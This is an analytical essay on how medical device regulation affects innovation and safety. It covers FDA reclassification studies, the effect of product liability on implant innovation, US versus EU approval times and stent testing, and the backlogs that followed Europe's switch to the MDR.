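In 1994 the FDA announced that new soft contact lenses for daily wear would need only 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval (PMA). The agency had considered the change for about ten years, partly because much of the evidence that the lenses were safe was in manufacturers' approval applications, which were not public. Lenses also worn overnight stayed in class III and still needed PMA.

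Two such similar products under different rules come close to an experiment on what a strict rule costs. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, collected every move to a lower class between 1980 and 2015. Some device types moved from class III to class II, as the lenses did, and others, including ventilator tubing and hospital beds, moved from class II to class I. Makers of devices moved to class I generally only had to register their factories. In a survey of 204 device companies, most of them at an early stage, meeting the FDA's requirements cost an average of $75 million for a class III device and $24 million for a class II device.

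### Why firms could not plan for the change

If firms had known that lighter rules were coming, some would have held products back until the rules took effect. Filings would then have dipped before the change and jumped after it, and Rogers could have mistaken delayed filings for new innovation. The method therefore depends on firms being unable to predict when the rules would change.

They probably couldn't. Powell (2018) argues that reclassification suffers from the same problems as the FDA's device reviews, which critics call slow, inefficient and unpredictable. The FDA moved a test for tacrolimus to class II because a company had petitioned about a similar test for another drug, cyclosporine. It moved an artificial blood vessel after Congress ordered the agency in 1997 to settle the status of old class III devices. Most moves from class II to class I came in two rounds, in 1996 and 1998,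 also after acts of Congress. For the 1996 round, the FDA scored devices on past injuries, expected use and benefits, but did not publish the exact cutoff. Rogers approximates the score by giving each death a weight of 0.38, each serious injury 0.30 and each lesser injury 0.12.

Rogers excluded from the main sample any move to class II that a company had requested. In those cases, patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement and the long-run effect was more than twice as large, presumably because companies petition when they have something ready to sell.

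The date was unpredictable, but the FDA did not choose the devices at random. It picked types with good safety records for their class, and Rogers says the results apply only to devices like these.

### How Rogers built the comparison

Twelve moves from class III to class II met the conditions, including those for digital mammography machines, spinal fusion implants and machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. Because the moves happened in different years, an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate might use contact lenses, which moved in 1994, as a comparison for spinal implants, which moved in 2007. If lens patents were still rising in 2007 because of the earlier move, the estimated effect on spinal implants would be too small.

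Rogers avoided this with a stacked design, building a separate dataset for each change, with one reclassified device type and comparison types whose rules did not change in the period, then combining them. The analysis adjusted for each device type's average level and for year-to-year changes within each dataset. It measured effects on patents from the announcement, since inventors can respond at once, but effects on device submissions only from the date the new rule took effect, usually two years later for moves to class II.

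Rogers used three comparison groups. The first contained device types that the FDA reclassified only after the study period, and the second contained types that treat similar conditions, such as overnight contact lenses as a comparison for daily ones. Rogers preferred the third, which matched each reclassified type with two that never changed class but had similar records over the previous five years. In the decade before the changes, the reclassified types and their matches showed no sign of diverging. Twelve cases are too few for the usual margins of error, so Rogers judged each estimate against how much the comparison types varied on their own.

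### More products, patents and firms

The table gives Rogers's estimates. "Before" is the average over the five years before reclassification, and "change" is how much the reclassified device types gained or lost relative to the matched group.

| Per device type per year | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (could be chance) |
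| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | – | – |
| New firms submitting a device | 0.07 | +0.42 | – | – |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.9 (borderline) | 0.21 | −0.4 (borderline) |

After a move from class III to class II, patent filings rose by about 140% and device submissions by about 315%. Entry by firms that had never submitted a device before rose by 600%, from about one firm every 14 years for each device type to one every two years. That percentage is so large because the starting rate was so low, but the market did change from having almost no new firms to having a steady few.

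Submissions jumped as soon as the new rule took effect, while patents rose gradually over several years. The jump probably includes finished products that firms had shelved because approval was too expensive. The slow rise in patents suggests that firms also started new research. Later patents cited the new patents two to three times as often as they cited earlier ones in the same device types, and investors valued the new patents about twice as highly. One soft contact lens patent, which led to a best-selling brand, had an estimated value of $930 million.

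Rogers found the patents by searching for words from the FDA's device descriptions, which also picks up some drugs and other related products. When only the patents that a language model judged to describe devices are counted, the increase is 7.8 patents a year instead of 11.6, but this is still about 155% because the starting level is lower too. Patents for closely related devices did not fall noticeably, so firms don't seem to have simply moved research away from them.

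The effects of moving from class II to class I were smaller and less certain. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Total patents rose by about 62% in the matched comparison, which could be chance, but the increase was larger and clearer against the other two groups. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 27% (Rogers gives 32%, which reads a logarithmic estimate directly as a percentage). The fall was about 13% when professional medical coders, instead of a language model, matched devices to procedures. The main price estimate covers only 15 device types, ten of them for blood tests, with two years of price data before the change.

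Prices did not change measurably after moves from class III to class II. Rogers's July 2023 draft had reported a 40% fall, based on claims data from one university hospital system, but the November 2023 draft left that result out. The November draft and the 2025 version both reported more new entry after moves to a lower class, but the size of the increase differed. For moves to class II, it was tenfold in the November draft and 600% in the 2025 version. For moves to class I, it was 200% in the November draft and 72% in the 2025 version.

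Small and inexperienced firms gained most. Rogers measured experience by the total time a firm had already spent waiting for FDA decisions. After a move to class II, submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter of firms and by about 50% among the most experienced. To check whether the newcomers were old companies under new names, Rogers looked at 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary. Stern's data had hinted that delay discourages small firms from going first, and here small firms became clearly more active after the rules were lightened.

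### Injuries after the change

Rogers concludes that serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly after devices moved from class III to class II. This is true of all serious events combined, but the separate results are less reassuring. Reports of hospitalisation rose by about three a year per device type in the matched comparison, from a base of 0.25, and the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. With an alternative estimator, the increase was significant against all three comparison groups.

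These are counts of reports, not rates of injury. If four times as many products reach the market and more patients use them, reports will rise even if each device is as safe as before. Rogers could not check this because only three of the twelve device types could be linked to records of medical procedures. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the devices became more dangerous to an individual patient or stayed equally safe.

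After the US moved devices from class II to class I, reports of hospitalisation fell, and reports of death and life-threatening events probably did too. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been. For the 15 device types with procedure records, serious events also fell per procedure.

In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, given at a Federal Trade Commission conference, the Brookings Institution economist Fiedler pointed out that these effects are too large for the tiny baselines. A device type with 0.14 hospitalisation reports a year cannot lose 1.8 of them, so the estimate can only mean that reports about the comparison devices rose much more. Reports could be expected to rise for all devices, because the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just when many devices moved to class I. The two groups' similar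 trends before 1996 are weak evidence, because both had hardly any reports then.

Fiedler suggested using only the kinds of report that the database had covered throughout. The 2025 version separately analyzes reports from everyone except manufacturers and finds that serious events fall there too. It also adds product recalls, which are harder to hide. From about seven years after the change, reclassified devices had roughly half as many recalls as the comparison group. This is useful support, but recall records begin only in 2000, after both rounds, so nobody can check whether the groups had similar recall rates beforehand.

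Another of Fiedler's objections still stands. Rogers values the new inventions by counting 20% of the stock market's valuation of the patents as a gain to society and treating the rest as profit taken from rivals. Fiedler questioned the 20% figure and asked why research costs were missing. The 2025 version keeps the same share. With that share, moving a device type from class III to class II brings $32 million a year in benefits and $10.9 million in harm, almost all of it from an estimated 1.08 extra deaths. The harm would exceed the benefits if the true share were below about 7%. The estimate of deaths is also uncertain, ranging from slightly fewer deaths to 2.4 more.

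### Lawsuits in place of approval

Rogers's main explanation for why devices became safer without review is that their makers lost a legal defence. American patients can sue the maker of a defective device under state law, but for much of the 1990s courts usually held that FDA clearance protected the maker, because federal law overrides state law. Class I devices have no clearance, so once a device moved to that class, its maker had to worry about what a jury might award.

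Two tests support this. The first compares firms by size, because small firms can escape the largest awards through bankruptcy and so have less reason to invest in safety. Among publicly traded companies, the larger ones were more than 150% more likely to patent a safety feature after the change. Smaller ones responded less, and their serious events fell less. The second test uses a 2015 round in which the FDA ended review for more than 200 class II device types. Most of their makers were already open to lawsuits, and neither injuries nor recalls changed measurably.

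A change in liability law makes this harder to interpret than Rogers allows. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* that 510(k) clearance did not generally block injury claims. Devices that moved to class I in 1998 had therefore lost much of their protection from lawsuits two years earlier, and the ruling may explain some of the improvement. The null result from 2015 also fits Fiedler's worry, since neither the reporting rules nor reported safety changed that year. The 2015 result still supports lighter rules, because ending review where firms could already be sued did no detectable harm, and about five more new firms a year filed patents for each device type.

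Lawsuits have drawbacks too, as a disaster with jaw implants showed. Vitek, the leading maker, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants broke up inside patients. With Vitek gone, 1,605 recipients and their spouses sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won every case that reached trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. The litigation frightened suppliers of other implant materials, and about 60% of those in one survey were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

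Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how this affected other implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints. They compared patents for these implants with patents for other devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits were concentrated. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad, so the shortage of materials probably mattered more than any general fear of implants.

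In Galasso and Luo's model, suppliers left instead of charging more because no price that implant makers could pay would cover the risk. Suppliers earned almost nothing from selling their materials for implants and a great deal from selling them for cars and textiles. In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. The suppliers had feared a risk they could not estimate, and the law made it both smaller and clearer.

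When the lawsuits target the device maker itself, the damage seems more limited. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Firms spent about seven years on average defending a large group of lawsuits, and during that time they were about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the product category under litigation. Submissions recovered soon after the case ended. The firms' patenting did not slow, their other product categories were unaffected, and devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer.

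These findings weaken any simple ranking of approval and liability. A firm seeking premarket approval must pass an expensive test, but since the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, approval has also blocked many injury claims. Galasso and Luo found that litigation against approved devices fell after the ruling. A firm with an unreviewed device reaches the market sooner but may not learn for years what a court will require of it.

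### How long a device has been on the market

Rogers's other explanation is that the devices had matured. When a type of device is new, a trial before sale may reveal ways it can fail that nobody knew about. After decades of use, engineers know the common failures and can write tests for them, so an individual review adds less.

To test this, Rogers dated each device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, whichever came first, and compared its age with the change in safety after it moved to a lower class. Rogers measured safety by the share of reported problems that were serious, which depends less on how many patients use a device than the number of reports does. For moves from class III to class II, that share tended to rise when the device type was under about 30 years old and fall when it was older. For moves from class II to class I, the dividing line was about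 63 years. More than 80% of today's class III device types are over 30 years old, which suggests to Rogers that many could safely move to a lower class.

The direction is plausible, but the thresholds are uncertain. The 30-year figure comes from 25 device types, and the calculation included several other factors. The FDA may also have had a reason to keep old devices in class III. Fiedler thought the types the FDA had moved to class II differed so much from the rest of class III that the results probably don't generalise. There is also a trade-off, because patents increased most when the FDA moved a device type early, before its risks were well known.

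The jaw implants are an example of an early mistake. The FDA had regulated them as class II devices, and surgeons liked Vitek's product, which soon became the leading one. Widespread failures appeared only several years later, and in 1993 the agency moved jaw implants up to class III.

Rogers's sample contains no such surprises, because the FDA moved device types only after it had seen how they performed. None of the devices sustains life, and the 2023 drafts state that the study measures improvements to existing products, not radical innovation. For these products, the study is strong evidence that strict rules reduce the number of new devices and keep out small firms. It provides little evidence about products with undiscovered dangers, where a trial before sale may be the cheapest way to find them.

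The study also cannot separate strictness from clarity. When the FDA moves a device to class II, it usually issues special controls, which are written requirements for that type of device. For devices that block blood vessels, it could write robust standards only after decades of clinical experience. Makers therefore usually got lighter and clearer rules together, and some of the extra innovation may have come from the clarity. Stern found that reviews were much shorter when there were written criteria, even for devices that still needed premarket approval. Moves to class I had mixed effects on clarity, because they removed any doubt about FDA review but left makers more exposed to the courts.

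Rogers suggests that some products in the first rush of submissions were already on sale in Europe, where the rules had been more lenient, and that their makers brought them to the United States once the FDA eased its requirements.

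## 1990s to 2012: Europe's lighter device rules and earlier launches

In the 2000s an American company with a new high-risk implant usually sold it in Europe before it sold it at home. The consultant Ralph Jugo traced 23 devices approved in both places, and the European approval came first every time, by an average of 3.5 years. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) collects this and 19 other studies of the two systems. The gap seems to have existed mainly for devices that needed premarket approval (PMA). The California Healthcare Institute and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found that such devices reached Europe about three years earlier. For devices on the 510(k) route, Europe's lead was about four months, and by 2010 it was 18 days. Where the FDA asked for no new clinical data, it cleared 65 of 105 products before Europe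 did. Kramer and colleagues thought the study's methods were obscure and that it probably favoured the industry. But the industry was complaining about American delays, so such a bias would tend to exaggerate the gap, which makes the small gap for 510(k) devices more believable.

### How a firm obtained a European certificate

Three directives from the 1990s set the European rules, which French-Mowat and Burnett (2012) describe in *How are medical devices regulated in the European Union?* The maker of a hospital bed, in class I, only had to declare in writing that the bed met the law's requirements. The maker of a heart valve, in class III, had to compile a technical file with drawings, manufacturing methods, a risk analysis, laboratory results and a clinical evaluation. The maker also sent a design dossier to a notified body, which examined the dossier and audited the firm's quality system.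 After issuing the certificate, it audited the firm every year.

Europe saved firms the most time on clinical evaluation, since the directives, unlike US law, did not require proof that a device was effective. In an article for the LSE Business Review, the economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town explain that European approval often took only laboratory tests or a small trial with no control group. For a comparable product, the FDA wanted a large randomised trial and had a say in its size, length and measures of success. A firm could also choose its European examiner from more than 70 notified bodies, all of them commercial organisations, which gave each some reason to be accommodating.

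The two systems differed because of their political history. American law came after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured several thousand women. The main European directive, adopted in 1993, came after a long and frustrating attempt to harmonise national rules on food and drugs. European officials wanted to avoid detailed approvals that each country would repeat, and they used the same approach for toys and pressure vessels.

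### What young American firms reported

Rogers and Stern took their figures for the cost of FDA approval from a survey by Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*. Of the 204 companies that answered, 90% were private, and the median company had 33 employees. The companies reported spending an average of $31 million to take a 510(k) device from concept to clearance, including $24 million on the stages that depended on the FDA. For a PMA device, they reported $94 million, including $75 million on those stages.

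Those stages include the clinical trials, so a firm would not have saved the full $75 million without the FDA. A careful maker would still run some trials to persuade surgeons or avoid lawsuits. The $24 million is also too high for an ordinary 510(k) device, which needs no trial. Makower and colleagues inferred from the size of the figures that most of the firms that answered had new products that needed clinical data.

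Firms reported that a PMA device took 54 months from first contact with the FDA to approval, compared with 11 months from first contact to certificate in Europe. Their products became available in the United States an average of two years later than in Europe, with lags ranging from 3 to 70 months. Part of the lag was by choice, because some firms expected a long and expensive American review and entered the European market first so that sales there could help pay for it.

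The complaints about unpredictability were even stronger than those about cost:

| Share of firms that rated the regulator "highly" or "mostly" so | FDA | European authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 22% | 85% |
| Reasonable | 25% | 91% |
| Transparent | 27% | 85% |

These ratings cannot show whether firms disliked the strictness of the American system or its lack of clarity, because firms rated Europe better on both. Firms may not separate the two, since a firm that expects to meet whatever requirements a regulator sets will probably call that regulator predictable.

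But some of the complaints are about clarity alone. For 44% of firms, the FDA replaced the lead reviewer or another key official partway through the review, and a new reviewer could have different expectations. More than a quarter had disagreed with the agency over how a trial should measure effectiveness. Firms also complained about outside advisers from the wrong field, such as an eye specialist assessing a heart device. Four in five agreed that the FDA had particular difficulty with truly novel technology, which fits Stern's finding that the first device of its kind takes longest to get approved. The venture capitalist Ryan Drant told Makower and colleagues that investors can manage a known risk, but not if the FDA "keeps moving the goalpost".

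The survey's exact numbers are hard to trust. Trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists paid for the survey and sent out the invitations. Makower ran a device company and worked for a venture firm, and he timed the survey to inform reviews of device regulation that were then under way. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but did not assess the method. About one in five companies in the target group responded, and companies with a grievance are more likely to respond. Makower and colleagues disclosed most of this, and added that some firms had refused to take part because they feared retribution from the FDA. Kramer and colleagues judged the industry surveys of this period to be poorly done.

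The FDA objected more specifically to the survey's method. Its spokesman told FDAnews, in *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010), that the survey "compared apples to oranges", because companies approach the FDA earlier in a device's development than they approach European bodies. This is a serious problem for the comparison of 54 months with 11, since the American figure included time spent on trials and the European figure may not have. It doesn't affect comparisons of approval dates such as Jugo's, which also show Europe well ahead. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Will Not Broadly Release Report Criticizing EU Oversight* reports that FDA officials also disputed the lag when they counted the time until insurers or health systems would pay. Makower and colleagues counted a device as available when it was legal to sell, whether or not anyone would pay for it.

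Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, was blunter at a congressional hearing in June 2011. "It's not a credible study," he said, according to MassDevice. Representative Patrick McHenry replied that Shuren had no better data for his own view that European devices were less safe. Shuren answered that Europe published nothing on its decisions, so nobody could compare the two. He also blamed the recession for making investors more sensitive to changes at the FDA.

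Shuren (2011) was more conciliatory in his written testimony, *Pathway to FDA Medical Device Approval*. He accepted that "insufficient clarity, consistency, and predictability" at the agency added to the cost of developing devices. He also said that more than half of 510(k) applications had quality problems, which caused delays that the firms could have avoided. The regulator and the industry therefore agreed that the American rules were unclear, but disagreed about how much harm this did and whose fault it was. Shuren also argued that FDA review helps the industry by giving buyers around the world confidence in American devices, which the survey could not test.

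### What European doctors learned from American trials

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated the value of that confidence for coronary stents, small metal mesh tubes that hold open narrowed arteries in the heart. Some stents release a drug that limits scar tissue. The data cover monthly prices and quantities from 2004 to 2013 for 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

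European doctors had far more choice. In an average month, 39 stents were on the European market and 11 on the American one. Four in five of the European products never reached the United States, though these made up only 23% of the stents European doctors implanted. Stents sold in both markets reached the United States an average of 10 months later, or 17 months later if they released a drug. American doctors had better evidence. Makers had published a trial before launch for 86% of the stents sold in the United States and 20% of those sold in Europe. The median number of patients in these trials was 1,313 in the United States and 280 in Europe. Most of the additional time in American trials was spent recruiting patients.

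Some stents were on sale in Europe while their makers were still testing them for the FDA, so European doctors could follow the results of American trials for some of the stents they used but not for others. Grennan and Town compared the two groups. Over two years on the European market, the use of a typical stent in an American trial rose about 2.7 times relative to the number of heart patients who got no stent. Its use also became much less erratic, as one would expect if doctors were becoming surer of its quality.

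Grennan and Town describe use of the other stents as flat, but their own estimates show that it rose by about half. The gap between the groups is still large, though a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Other evidence makes learning the most likely explanation. The pattern does not appear for the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, which faced similar rules in both places. Trial results could also hurt a product. Johnson & Johnson bought a stent called CoStar after promising early results, but the full American trial showed that it worked less well than existing stents, and CoStar's European market share fell sharply.

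A European certificate showed doctors that a stent had passed, but usually not how well it worked. Doctors apparently learned almost nothing from using the stents either, because each doctor sees few patients with any one model, and nobody in Europe systematically linked the model to what happened to patients afterwards. Britain's device regulator admitted, in documents quoted in BMJ's *Europeans are left to their own devices*, that devices with the CE mark could enter widespread use "without any organised monitoring of the outcomes".

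### Access against risk

Grennan and Town then built a model of how doctors choose. A doctor in the model values a stent at its expected quality, minus a penalty for uncertainty and a small amount for its price. The penalty is (ρ/2) × σ², where ρ measures how much the doctor dislikes risk and σ is the margin of uncertainty about the stent's quality. Testing shrinks σ. In the model's units, the estimates work out roughly as:

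1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × (months of American-style trials)

The first number measures how much doctors know about a new stent before anyone tests it. The second measures how much the European tests add, which is about as much as a year of American trials. Each further month of trials adds 1.6 but removes less uncertainty than the month before, so extending a trial brings less and less benefit. The table shows what would happen if every stent on the market had the same amount of testing.

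| Testing before sale | Uncertainty about quality (σ) | Heart patients who get a stent | Average shortfall from the benefit expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European tests only | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| European tests and 12 more months | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| European tests and 24 more months | 0.12 | 29.7% | $252 |

The table covers patients who have had an X-ray examination of their heart arteries. Without any testing, the market would be about half its size, because doctors would often choose another treatment over a stent of unknown quality. Grennan and Town conclude that testing is critical for this market to work. The no-testing estimate in the first row is the least certain, because no firm sold untested stents in any country in the data and the calculation assumes that firms would not change their prices or withdraw products. Grennan and Town think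 it may understate the damage, because it leaves out the possibility that firms would hide what they knew about bad products.

Longer trials also delay patients' access to good stents, and Grennan and Town assume that each additional month costs the maker $1.6 million, a figure from Makower's survey. They estimated the number of new stents over ten years in two extreme cases. If every firm launched regardless of the cost, there would be 78 new stents with three additional months of trials and 76 with twelve. If firms launched only when their expected profit covered the cost of the trials, there would be 46 and 32.

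In both cases, patients do best with about 16 or 17 months of trials beyond what Europe required. Grennan and Town conclude that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Their conclusion is convincing for drug-releasing stents, which reached the US 17 months after Europe, but less so for all stents together, which arrived an average of 10 months later. That lag is well short of the optimum in the case where every firm launches, and closer to the edge of the margin of error in the other.

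Requiring the optimal amount of testing would have raised total benefit in Europe by 4–6%, and the benefit to patients by 5–7%. But Europe was already learning from the American trials without paying for them. When Grennan and Town allow for this, the total gain falls to 1–2.7%, and the lower estimate could be zero. If the United States had dropped its additional tests, Europe would have lost 6.4%. Europe's light rules were therefore less of a mistake than they look, as long as the FDA stayed strict.

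### What required tests add to a market

In the earlier example, approval brought in enough buyers to make an unprofitable project worth building. The same effect has been measured for stents. Doctors learn from the tests which products work, so more patients get stents, and a good stent has a bigger market in which to earn back its development costs.

Firms might not run those tests without a rule. Grennan and Town estimate that the additional trials often cost makers more than they earn from them, since much of the benefit goes to patients. Some of the makers' gain comes from delaying new rivals, which helps only the firms already in the market.

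A larger market also does not mean more products. If firms have to recover the cost of their trials, a stricter rule leaves patients with fewer new stents. Patients lose little at first, because the weaker stents drop out first. But European patients gained nearly 10% from new stents over the decade, and that gain came from greater variety, while average quality stayed flat. A stent for an unusual kind of blockage has few buyers, so it is the hardest to test at a profit.

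Grennan and Town took the stents firms had invented as given and did not study how rules affect early research. Their results therefore don't contradict Rogers, who found more innovation after the FDA eased its rules for older device types, where doctors presumably had less to learn from another trial. In the stent model, too, more testing is worth less when there is less to learn. If the quality of new stents had varied half as much, Europe's existing tests would have been about enough. If trials had cost five times as much and firms had to recover that cost, Europe would have gained nothing overall from requiring more of them.

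Stents are also well suited to testing, because the doctors who implant them are a small group of specialists who follow trial results closely, and by 2004 stents were an established product that the FDA knew how to judge. Both regions required basic safety tests, so the study measures only the value of further evidence on how well a stent works.

Better monitoring after sale could replace some testing before sale. If doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no cost, further trials before sale would be unnecessary and the total benefit would rise by 15–18%. European regulators were far from having the records this would require.

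### The failures that led Europe to tighten its law

Europe changed its law mainly because devices had injured people, although there was little evidence that its system was less safe overall. Industry argued that strict American review did not make devices any safer. BCG's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011) compared serious recall rates in Europe and the United States, and Grennan and Town report that it found no difference for devices sold in both. But recalls depend on someone noticing a fault and reporting it. When researchers asked manufacturers for safety data on devices recalled in Britain, only 2% supplied any.

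The FDA replied with examples. Shuren told Congress in February 2011 that European bodies had approved several devices that the FDA had rejected, and that makers later recalled them for safety reasons, according to Medical Xpress (2011). In May 2012 the agency listed 12 devices that had gone on sale in Europe but not in the United States. According to Grennan and Town, four had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would have failed the American test of effectiveness. "This is the evidence," the FDA's William Maisel said, as reported by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Because the FDA chose the 12 itself, the list shows that such failures happened but not how common they were.

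A later BMJ study covered a wider sample of 309 heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe. Becker's Spine Review reports that the United States had also approved 67% of them, and that Europe had approved 63% of those before the United States did. Devices that Europe approved first had nearly three times the rate of safety alerts and recalls, according to the trade magazine 24x7. This is better evidence than a list of cases, but firms may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

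*The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation* attributes the change mainly to two scandals. In one, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone not meant for medical use. Silicone breast implants were in class III, which had the most demanding European procedure, but PIP's notified body still missed the fraud for years. A larger trial before sale would probably not have caught it, because the company was deceiving its auditors about the material. Surprise inspections and tests of implants taken from the shelf would have had a better chance.

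The other scandal concerned hip implants made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, which failed early in many patients. Better clinical evidence before sale might well have exposed the problem. However, the FDA had cleared a version of the hip through the 510(k) route, so the failure was not purely European.

Investigators criticised both the approval process and the way notified bodies examined manufacturers. Public and political pressure led the EU to review the directives and replace them with the MDR, which requires more clinical evidence from manufacturers and closer supervision of notified bodies.

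## 2012 to 2026: Europe tightens its device law and firms launch first in the US

In Makower's 2010 survey, young American device companies rated European authorities far more predictable than the FDA. A 2022 survey of 104 senior executives by BCG and UCLA Biodesign, a medical technology programme, found almost the reverse. According to MedTech Dive, 62% called the American route for standard devices predictable, and 22% said the same of the European one. The two surveys covered different kinds of company, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the swing is too large to ignore. Both regulators changed their rules between the two surveys.

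### What the FDA changed

When device makers began paying user fees in 2002, the FDA's speed targets counted only the days an application was with the agency. When Congress renewed the fees in 2012, the FDA and the industry added targets for the average total time to a decision, including the time firms take to respond. For premarket approval (PMA), the target was 385 days for 2017 and 290 days for 2022. The older devices in Stern's data took an average of about 550 days. The comparison is rough because the targets cover every kind of decision, while Stern timed only approvals. Actual times may also have differed from the targets.

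The FDA also encouraged firms to ask what evidence they needed before they paid to collect it. A firm can send written questions about a planned trial, and the agency replies in writing and often holds a meeting. This is meant to prevent late surprises like the one Acorn Cardiovascular had over the size of its trial, but the FDA may still change its mind when it sees the results.

A 2012 law let firms with new devices of low or moderate risk use the De Novo route to ask the FDA directly for a lower risk class. Before then, a firm first had to file a 510(k) application and wait for the FDA to reject it because nobody sold a similar device. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it publishes the requirements for that type of device, and later makers can use the 510(k) route.

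Congress created the Breakthrough Devices programme in 2016 for devices that could treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly disabling conditions better than existing ones. Their makers get priority review and frequent contact with reviewers, who may accept a more flexible trial design, but the legal standard for approval stays the same. In the BCG survey, 88% of executives found the programme's guidance at least somewhat clear, and 75% believed it would bring devices to patients earlier. Only 33% called the FDA's treatment of digital products predictable.

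The FDA had also aimed to make the United States the priority market for new kinds of device. MedTech Dive reports that in the agency's own assessment, almost two-thirds of makers of such devices planned to launch there first or at the same time as in other major markets. That measure is generous because it includes firms that planned to launch everywhere at once. Most of these reforms made the American rules clearer and left the strictest test in place. The De Novo change also made the rules lighter for some new devices.

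### What Europe demanded

The MDR raises the requirements for clinical evidence. It also makes firms keep collecting data after launch and report regularly on safety. For some high-risk devices, an expert panel comments on the notified body's assessment. The law moved some products into higher risk classes as well.

The MDR applied to existing devices too. A hip implant that surgeons had used for fifteen years needed a new certificate, and its maker might have to produce clinical evidence that nobody had asked for when it was new. Citeline's *Extensive EU Medtech Regulatory Survey Reveals Scale Of MDR Hurdles* reports figures from the trade association MedTech Europe. More than 500,000 devices in Europe had certificates under the old directives, and 69,239 had received certificates under the MDR in the three years the survey covered.

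Some of these stricter rules should have raised sales enough to cover their cost. In the stent market, doctors used a product more once they could read the results of its American trial. The MDR was supposed to bring the same benefit by making summaries of the evidence public in a database called Eudamed. But the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that fewer than half of clinical investigation reports and summaries were public. Use of the first parts of the database became compulsory only in May 2026. Firms were therefore paying for evidence that many doctors could not see. The evaluation reports no major safety scandal since the MDR began, but the earlier data are too poor for a comparison, and many devices on sale still have certificates issued under the old rules.

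### Why a queue formed

Notified bodies needed a new appointment before they could certify anything under the MDR. According to the evaluation, this took 1,041 days on average. A body that applied when the law entered into force in May 2017, and took the average time, would have been appointed in about April 2020. The rules were due to apply from May 2020, so it would have had weeks to certify devices that makers had built up over decades.

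The body and its national authority controlled the slowest steps. It took a median of 245 days for the authority to check on site that a body had corrected its faults. Another 197 days usually passed between the opinion of the joint European assessment team and the authority's decision. The most recent body to complete the process took 745 days. By October 2025 there were 51 bodies for medical devices, and the Commission now considers their capacity comparable to that under the old directives.

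The EU dealt with the queue mainly by postponing deadlines. In April 2020 it delayed the start of the MDR by a year because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it kept old certificates valid until the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided that the maker applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by September 2024. It also granted extensions in 2022 and 2024 under a related law on laboratory tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission admits that repeated extensions reduced the risk of shortages but could not solve the underlying problems.

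The extensions also discouraged improvements, because a device keeps its old certificate only if its maker doesn't change it significantly. MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) suggests that this may explain why makers worked less on devices certified under the directives. Such work decreased at 51% of large companies and increased at 20%, while among small and medium-sized companies it decreased at 47% and increased at 18%. A company with a better version of its infusion pump could keep selling the old model until 2028 or apply for a certificate for the new one and wait.

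Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reports that notified bodies had 2,780 certificates under the two laws in 2022, 5,627 in 2023, 11,292 in 2024 and 16,453 in 2025. About 85% were for medical devices. These look like running totals, though the article is not clear on this. If so, the number of certificates issued each year fell from about 5,700 in 2024 to 5,200 in 2025, while many devices still had old certificates.

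Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, said that its members laid off staff in 2025 because they had too few applications. The number of internal staff who assess devices fell by 8% and the number of subcontractors by 21%. The association expected submissions to keep falling until politicians voted on a revision of the law. The theory of waiting predicts this when officials promise a lighter rule soon, and the 2023 extension also made it easier for firms to wait. Europe had too few examiners at first and may be short of them again as the 2027 and 2028 deadlines approach, because a new assessor needs 12 to 18 months of training.

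### How long a certificate takes, and who causes the delay

In MedTech Europe's survey, certifying a firm's quality system took an average of 19.5 months, and assessing a product's technical file took an average of 21.8 months. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports a median of 19 to 22 months, but MedTech Europe calculated averages, which a few very slow cases can raise. Team-NB puts the usual time at 13 to 18 months. In the Commission's evaluation, most certificates took 6 to 18 months if they covered only the quality system, and 13 to 24 months if they also covered a product.

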